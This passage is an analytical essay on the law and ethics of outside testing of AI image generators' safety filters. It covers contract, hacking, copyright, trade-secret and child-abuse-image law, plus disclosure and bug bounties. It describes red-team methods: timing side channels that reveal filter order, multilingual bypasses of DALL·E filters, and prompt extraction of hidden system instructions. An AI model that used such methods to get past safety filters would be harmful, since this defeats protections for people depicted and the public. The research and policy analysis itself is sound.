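A developer could also claim damages. Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, customers who broke the restrictions on use lost their protection against claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. A separate clause capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, so OpenAI could normally recover at most $300 from a researcher who had spent $300. The cap did not apply to wilful misconduct, but OpenAI might argue that a deliberate breach was wilful.

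Such claims ended differently in two American cases about other kinds of service. In 2022, a federal court in California found that hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024, another judge of the same court dismissed a claim by X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts for research on hate speech. X wanted compensation for the loss of advertisers who left after reading the research. The judge concluded that X was trying to punish the organisation for its speech and could not recover those losses as contract damages. X appealed. Neither case decides whether a ban on safety testing is enforceable, but the second suggests that a developer would struggle to recover the cost of bad publicity from the timing researcher.

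### Unauthorised access in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors and companies once argued that breaking a website's terms could count as exceeding authorised access.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of this argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to search a licence-plate database. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using a permitted area for an improper purpose is not enough. The court called this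 a "gates-up-or-down" test.

The court left open in a footnote whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or can also be a rule in a contract. A developer could therefore argue that its terms put part of a service off limits. This argument would be weak against the timing study, because the researcher has a valid account, uses the official interface and receives only the replies the service sends. An attempt to extract a model's hidden instructions is a harder case, because the developer might describe the instructions as a closed area.

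*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to the work of an outside auditor. Researchers wanted to test recruitment websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, although the sites' terms prohibited false information. Fearing prosecution, they challenged the CFAA on free-speech grounds. A federal district court in Washington, DC, concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the Act, so the researchers' plans were lawful under it. The court therefore dismissed the case without ruling on free speech. The decision supports auditors, but it does not bind other courts.

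A suspension can change a researcher's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a breach of terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. But it found Power Ventures liable because the company kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and switched IP addresses to get around a block. If the developer suspended the timing researcher and told them not to return, opening a second account to finish the study would carry much more legal risk than the first 600 requests did.

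In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, if the results are used mainly to make that class of product or its users safer. Under the policy, some breaches of terms, such as creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, should also not lead to charges by themselves.

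The policy offers limited protection. It is an instruction to prosecutors that the department can withdraw, and it does not stop a company from suing under the CFAA (which usually requires losses of at least $5,000) or a state from enforcing its own computer-crime law. It also refers to security flaws. A way past an image filter might be one, but a filter that wrongly blocks jam, or flags one dialect more than another, is harder to call a security flaw.

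### The UK Computer Misuse Act

In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function while intending to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and lacks consent for access "of the kind in question".

British law has no equivalent of *Van Buren*. In *R v Bow Street Magistrates, ex parte Allison* (1999), the House of Lords held that an American Express employee could commit an offence by opening customer accounts that were not assigned to her, even though she was technically able to open any account. The limit came from her employer's instructions, so a British court might also give weight to a developer's written rules. But *Allison* concerned data that the employee was not supposed to see, whereas the timing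 researcher sees only replies to their own requests. The prosecution would also have to prove that the researcher knew this access was unauthorised. A conviction seems unlikely, although the Act leaves more room for argument than US federal law does.

Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a defence for researchers. The government asked for views on reform in 2021 and held a consultation in 2023. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Defendants cannot rely on his statement in court. Such a defence might also exclude people who measure refusal rates or bias without finding a conventional security flaw.

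### The 2024 copyright ruling

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

In the round that ended in October 2024, campaigners asked for an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this would have included research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, supported the exemption, according to its *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*. But the Register, Shira Perlmutter,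 recommended against it, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) notes that the Librarian adopted all her recommendations.

Perlmutter accepted that the research mattered but held that its obstacles came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, similarly told journalists that the Office had traced the researchers' difficulties to companies' terms of service and safety guidelines, not to technical locks. An exemption would have removed only the penalty for breaking a lock, so OpenAI or Midjourney could still have closed a researcher's account.

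The refusal did not make AI research illegal. The Hacking Policy Council, which took part in the proceeding, wrote in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that the final rule clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201. This is an advocate's reading, and a court could disagree about a particular technique. The timing study does not depend on it, because the researcher does not bypass any technical measure. For someone who does bypass an image filter, the best argument is that the filter controls what the generator draws and does not control access to a copyrighted work.

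The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened a new round on 9 June, and *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives 24 August as the deadline for new petitions. The Office published its proposals on 28 October. Any petition for AI research would face the 2024 objection again unless it identified an actual technical lock that section 1201 prevents researchers from opening. Exemptions renewed in this round will last from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*.

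### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

A developer could claim that its blocklists, thresholds or order of filters are trade secrets. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because it is secret. The owner must also show that someone wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it. The Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means, and expressly excludes reverse engineering from that category.

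US law is less settled where a contract prohibits reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced such a ban in a software licence, so a tester who ignores one can be liable for breach of contract. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), however, a federal court in California held that reverse engineering in breach of a licence was not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret under that state's law. If other courts agreed, the timing researcher might learn the order of OpenAI's filters in breach of its agreement without misappropriating a trade secret.

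The number of requests may matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a program to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a website that gave them to the public for free. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote, because the bulk collection might capture a protected database that no person could copy by hand. Collecting six hundred response times is very far from that, but a long campaign to reconstruct a blocklist word by word would be closer.

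In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that someone at Pathway had used another person's medical credentials to get access, then written prompts to make the system's language model reveal its hidden instructions. A complaint contains only allegations and sets no precedent. The alleged conduct also involved misrepresentation, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act treats as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, whereas the timing researcher uses a real name and a legitimate account.

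The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive makes it lawful to learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. The same applies to a product the tester lawfully possesses, if no valid duty limits what the tester may learn from it. The directive's preamble adds that parties can agree otherwise by contract, and a developer would argue that its terms are such an agreement. The researcher could reply that the condition about duties applies only to products in the tester's possession, and that an image service is available to the public. A court would also have to decide whether a remote service is a "product or object".

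### The European right to test software

EU copyright law gives software users a stronger right. Article 5(3) of the 2009 Software Directive allows anyone entitled to use a copy of a program to observe, study or test how it functions in order to determine the ideas behind it. They must do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term that contradicts this right.

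In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to a company that had bought a licence for a statistics program and studied its behaviour to write a competing one. The court held that the seller could not use the licence to prevent this, as long as the buyer did not infringe the copyright in the program. It also held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality.

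Article 5(3) refers to a "copy" of the program, which is a problem for the timing researcher. SAS's customer ran the program on its own computers, but an image service keeps its generator and filters on the developer's servers, so on the natural reading the researcher has no copy to test. A lawyer could argue that the rule is meant to keep ideas free for study, and that companies should not escape it by moving software to a server. But that is an argument about what the law should cover, and the researcher would be unwise to rely on it.

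The right clearly applies to software that the tester lawfully runs, such as an open-weight generator with a safety filter. It may also apply to the part of a web application that a service sends to the user's browser, but not to the moderation stages that stay on the server. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all ban reverse engineering except where the law protects it. That exception does not cover remote services if the legal right does not extend to them.

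### Sexual images of minors

Contract terms and hacking laws usually give a careful tester some latitude, but the law on sexual images of children gives almost none. US federal law prohibits knowingly producing, receiving or possessing child pornography, and since 2003 the definition has included computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child. A separate law covers obscene images of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists.

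Neither law has a general exception for research. These offences depend mainly on what the image shows and what the person knew, and a good purpose is not a defence. Congress provided a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. It is meant for people who come across the material and would not protect someone who set out to make a service generate it. The Justice Department's policy on security research covers only the CFAA.

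Some of the legal boundaries are in dispute. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against Steven Anderegg for possessing obscene AI-generated images of minors, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing such images stand, so the decision does not protect a researcher who causes a service to produce them. Because of this legal risk, nobody outside a developer can safely measure some of the most important image filters directly.

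Under English law, someone charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child can argue that they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the court accepted that genuine research could qualify but told courts to treat such claims with scepticism. This general defence does not extend to making an image, and the law treats generating a realistic image as making it.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would create a specific defence for testing. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to check whether models can produce child abuse images, under conditions on how they handle the material. The government argued that without this defence, developers who tested a model thoroughly before release would risk prosecution. The defence would cover only authorised people and tests, so an academic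 would need authorisation even for a test they believed was in the public interest.

### Rights of access in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to provide data to vetted researchers. The rule covers services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures these services take against them. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

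Under Article 40, a vetted researcher could request internal records, possibly including moderation logs. But the article applies to designated platforms and search engines, and an image generator that only returns pictures to the person who requested them is not clearly either one. A generator built into a designated service is more likely to be covered. When the Commission began investigating Grok in January 2026, it examined the risks of X's decision to add Grok to its platform.

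A second part of Article 40 gives qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstacles to this access. It objected, among other things, to terms of service that banned eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. A platform therefore cannot always use its contract to block this access. This helps little with research on response times, because they are not data that a platform has published.

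Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can include large image generators. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

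These powers belong to the Commission, and the Act gives outside researchers no right to use them. A researcher could take part as an appointed expert, or could publish findings that lead the Commission to ask for documents. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Voluntary safe harbours

Where the law gives researchers no right to test, a developer can promise not to punish them. Many technology companies already do this for conventional security research. They publish rules for finding and reporting vulnerabilities and treat anyone who follows them as authorised. This removes most of the risk under the CFAA and the contract.

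*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed extending such promises to AI research through a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would commit developers not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance and by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. The technical safe harbour matters more for the timing study, since the researcher is far more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit.

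The exceptions in current terms come close to a safe harbour, but only for people the developer has already accepted. A developer that chooses its testers can refuse those it expects to be critical. For the harmless timing study, the researcher could ask for written permission that names the accounts, states the number of requests and grants the right to publish. But this would make it easier for the developer to give those accounts special treatment.

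## Research ethics and disclosure to developers

A developer's permission protects the researcher, but a lawful and permitted test can still harm other people. It can produce degrading pictures of someone who never agreed to take part. People who label the results may have to look at hundreds of disturbing images. Tests also use computing time, and if the service sends suspicious conversations to human reviewers, they give those reviewers more to read. The published results may also help people generate the forbidden pictures.

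Researchers can avoid some of these harms in how they design a study. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok used photographs of themselves and one another, so they didn't need pictures of anyone else. A timing study can use harmless prompts that a filter blocks by mistake. But a study of how a service handles harmful requests has to send some, and comparing two refusal rates reliably can take hundreds of requests. A much smaller study would expose people to less harmful material, but it might be too small to answer its question, and then the exposure would have served no purpose.

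### How the DALL·E researchers limited harm

Villa and colleagues used DALL·E as ordinary customers and stayed within OpenAI's rate limits, although the attacker they imagined could send any number of requests. This protected other customers from a slower service. The load was small anyway, since their 3,402 multilingual prompts equal about 0.01 per cent of the 34 million images that users had made each day since the launch of DALL·E 2, according to an estimate they cite. Staying within the rate limits is little evidence that the study avoided other harms, because the limits restrict the number of requests and not their content.

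The three researchers automated the work where they could and handled all the harmful prompts and pictures themselves, which spared assistants and paid annotators. They still saw some of the material, and their ethics statement mentions neither limits on viewing time nor support afterwards. Automation reduces exposure but can introduce errors, as the unreliable judge in the intellectual-property survey did. A script can count acceptances and refusals without anyone opening an image, which avoids this problem. The blocklist experiment also produced no pictures of the political leaders it named, because DALL·E 2 refused every request.

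The researchers reported the exposed ChatGPT messages to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged the report on 22 October. The researchers also sent OpenAI the paper before publishing it. They presented it in August 2025, almost ten months after the report, which gave OpenAI time to close the leak before the public learned of it. Their disclosure statement gives no date for a fix, so readers can't tell whether that was long enough. It also doesn't mention warning other developers, although the paper argues that the same weaknesses could affect other systems.

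In the public dataset, Villa and colleagues replaced each harmful prompt with a SHA-256 hash, so other researchers can count how often a prompt failed without reading it. They need the encrypted full version to check whether a prompt was harmful or whether the 19 counterexamples to the Moderation API concerned similar subjects. Hashing also doesn't hide a prompt from someone who already has it, and Villa and colleagues took their base prompts from earlier studies.

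### Whether the paper needed its bypass results

The paper also describes ways to bypass DALL·E's filters. Its claims about where the filters operate are based mainly on response times and errors, so they would be equally strong without the bypasses.

The evidence that DALL·E 3's safeguards covered some languages poorly is a set of harmful requests that got through, but acceptance rates for each language would have supported the claim without working examples. The bypass results probably also exposed the researchers to more harmful images. A script can record that a service accepted a request, but a person or a reliable classifier has to examine the picture to establish that it is harmful.

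Researchers still have reasons to publish such results. A developer may dismiss a weakness that nobody has demonstrated, and other companies can test their own products for it once it is published. Researchers had already found the same language problem in chat models, so the general idea was not new to abusers. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine-learning conference, is more sceptical of research on jailbreaks, which are techniques for making a model ignore its safeguards. Its author accepts that even incremental papers can build a research community, but would prefer people to work on problems where they can make more difference.

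Structural findings can help abusers, so the paper would have carried some risk even without the bypasses. Villa and colleagues warn that response times could give an automated attack feedback on each attempt. Still, they could have published acceptance rates and shared the working details only with OpenAI and researchers who asked, without weakening their claims much. They took roughly this approach with their dataset, but the paper prints some of the test prompts.

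### A child wearing glasses

Criminal law prevents outsiders from testing directly whether a generator can produce sexual images of children. Researchers can instead use a proxy, a harmless category that resembles the forbidden one in the respect they want to study. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues used "a child wearing glasses" in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025).

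Creţu and colleagues tested a safeguard that acts on the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, because a generator can combine things it has learned separately. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these organisations' recommendations. The researchers removed pictures of children from two public datasets, trained generators on what remained, and checked whether the generators could still draw a child wearing glasses, a proxy for sexual imagery of children. Human raters judged the pictures, so the proxy protected them as well as the researchers.

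The study measures difficulty by the number of attempts needed. If each prompt succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If the chance of success per attempt, *r*, is 0.10, it takes 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The filtered generators needed at most 12 prompts to produce a child wearing glasses "with high probability". If "high probability" means 95 per cent, the success rate was at least 22 per cent per prompt.

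Imperfect detection helps explain the result. The best of more than 20 automated methods found 94 per cent of the pictures of children, so a dataset with 50 million such pictures would still contain 3 million after filtering. The researchers also found that someone who could retrain a model could undo the protection, even if the original filtering had been perfect.

The proxy provides good evidence that removing most pictures of children does not stop a generator from drawing children or combining them with something else it has learned. It can't show how many attempts the illegal category would take, because sexual content may be more or less common in the training data than glasses, and harder or easier to combine with a child. The children drawn by the filtered generators also looked at least six years older than those drawn by the unfiltered ones. The proxy still counts these images as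 successes, but Creţu and colleagues note that an abuser may have further requirements, such as realism.

Such a proxy is even less useful for studying the text and image filters in a commercial service. Those filters should allow a request for a picture of a child wearing glasses, so its acceptance is no evidence of whether they would block an illegal request. To test a filter, a researcher needs harmless content that the service has chosen to block. OpenAI's 2025 ban on editing photorealistic pictures of children made such a test possible, because an adult could have uploaded their own childhood photographs. This would have tested the classifier that recognises children, but not the separate classifiers for child sexual abuse material.

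Researchers can use harmless prompts to measure the side effects of filtering directly. Creţu and colleagues found that the filtered generators had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and also had more trouble drawing young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or "mother".

### When there is no single fault to repair

The exposed ChatGPT messages fit the usual procedure for software vulnerabilities. The researcher reports a fault, the company reproduces and fixes it, and then one of them publishes the details. OpenAI could fix this leak by no longer sending the unnecessary data to the browser, then check that it had stopped arriving. OpenAI also has a procedure for giving a vulnerability a CVE identifier, a reference number in a public catalogue. The number stays reserved until disclosure, when the public entry links to an advisory that can credit whoever reported the vulnerability.

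A harmful prompt that gets past an image service may have no comparable repair. The text filter may have misjudged it, the rewriting model may have made it look milder, or the image filter may have missed the result. Blocking that one prompt leaves its paraphrases untouched, and lowering a threshold to catch them would increase over-refusal. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons why the company excluded jailbreaks from its rewards:

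- A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so its impact is hard to assess.
- Google rewards the first person to report a problem, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.
- The number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite, and preventing them all may be infeasible.

The first reason applies less well to image services, because a degrading picture of a real person can harm that person even if someone else generated it in their own session. The other two reasons apply fully.

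Random behaviour also complicates disclosure. A researcher can usually demonstrate a software fault on demand, but an image filter might miss the same prompt only one time in five. The researcher therefore has to report the failure rate, the number of attempts and their dates, and the developer needs a similar number of attempts to check a fix.

Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 if they earn a reward of at least $10,000, after waiting at least 30 days from the repair. A moderation failure that the developer can only make less frequent has no clear repair date, so the researcher and the developer would have to agree a publication date in advance.

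### Where researchers can report a failure

Companies pay outsiders for useful reports through bug bounties. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a risk of abuse but may not count as security vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks are outside its scope, as are general bypasses of the content policy without a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The leaked ChatGPT messages might qualify as exposed proprietary information. An image filter that misses one harmful prompt in 50 probably would not qualify, because no discrete step would fix it.

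In July, OpenAI (2026) announced an ongoing private programme offering $50,000 for universal jailbreaks that defeat a predefined biosafety test. The test makes success easy to define, which removes one of the usual objections to paying for jailbreaks. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the programme suits a company that wants private warnings better than a researcher who wants to publish.

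Google introduced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. The programme took over AI issues from an older one on abuse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks and alignment issues (unwanted behaviour by the model itself) are out of scope, although Google still encourages people to report them.

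| Programme | Main subject | Bypass of an image filter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional software vulnerabilities | Probably out of scope |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Misuse of AI agents, leaks of proprietary information, weaknesses in account controls | Normally out of scope, with case-by-case exceptions |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks of a biosafety test | Out of scope |
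| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Out of scope for rewards if it only produces forbidden content |

The rewards favour conventional faults. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the maximum payment in its security programme to $172,000, including bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). None of these programmes offers a reward for showing that a filter wrongly refuses harmless requests.

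Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes how invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed reviewers until Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in that programme. A tester with 200 similar failures should therefore send one checked report with the failure rate and a few examples, rather than 200 reports.

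*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the user accessed it, although developers said they needed both, along with the user's location. An image service's chat interface and programming interface can lead to different pipelines, so developers may be unable to reproduce a problem if the report omits these details.

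The comparison builds on a broad definition of a reportable flaw that Longpre and others proposed in 2025. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This could include a filter that treats one dialect worse than another, although a security programme would probably reject a report of it. Longpre and colleagues turned the idea into a form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Users can download the finished report or send it to several developers and public databases at once, which could have helped Villa and colleagues warn other companies about shared weaknesses.

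Longpre and colleagues' reporting form asks at the start whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the reporter is told which authorities to contact and cannot continue with the normal submission. Few of the systems in the comparison gave such guidance, although keeping or sending the evidence can itself be a crime. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

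### The dispute over secrecy

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping the details of their filters secret. Someone who doesn't know which stage refused a request has to guess what to change, and each guess takes time and may draw attention to the account. A published blocklist or threshold removes much of that guesswork. If a weakness can't be fixed quickly, its details also stay useful to abusers for longer than those of a patched software fault.

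Villa and colleagues object to secrecy, citing earlier work on Stable Diffusion as evidence that it does not protect a system well enough, but several of their own countermeasures would hide more from outsiders. These positions are compatible if secrecy only delays attacks on a filter that would also hold up under public testing. Once the developer has removed the signals outsiders need, however, they can't confirm that the filter would hold up.

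Secrecy may also hinder auditors more than determined attackers. An attacker needs only one success and can ignore the terms of use, while an auditor needs a representative sample and risks the whole study if the service suspends the account. Villa and colleagues note that a well-funded attacker could spread requests over many accounts. Casual abusers are probably easier to discourage, and there may be far more of them. Nobody appears to have measured how much secrecy delays determined attackers or casual abusers, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

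The disadvantage is clearer for people whose harmless requests are refused. A user who gets a generic refusal can't tell a mistake from a rule and has little to put in an appeal. These errors also attract less attention than harmful pictures because there is no image to share. Kim and colleagues could measure how often NSFW-T wrongly flagged prompts in Chicano English because the classifier is public, but the same fault in a closed filter could last for years.

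Developers can disclose some facts at much lower risk than others. Blocklists, thresholds and the rate of missed harmful prompts in each language would help abusers decide where to concentrate their efforts. Overall false-positive rates, the broad categories a service blocks and the way to appeal would help them far less. For example, OpenAI could have included over-refusal scores in its two 2026 system cards without revealing how any filter works.
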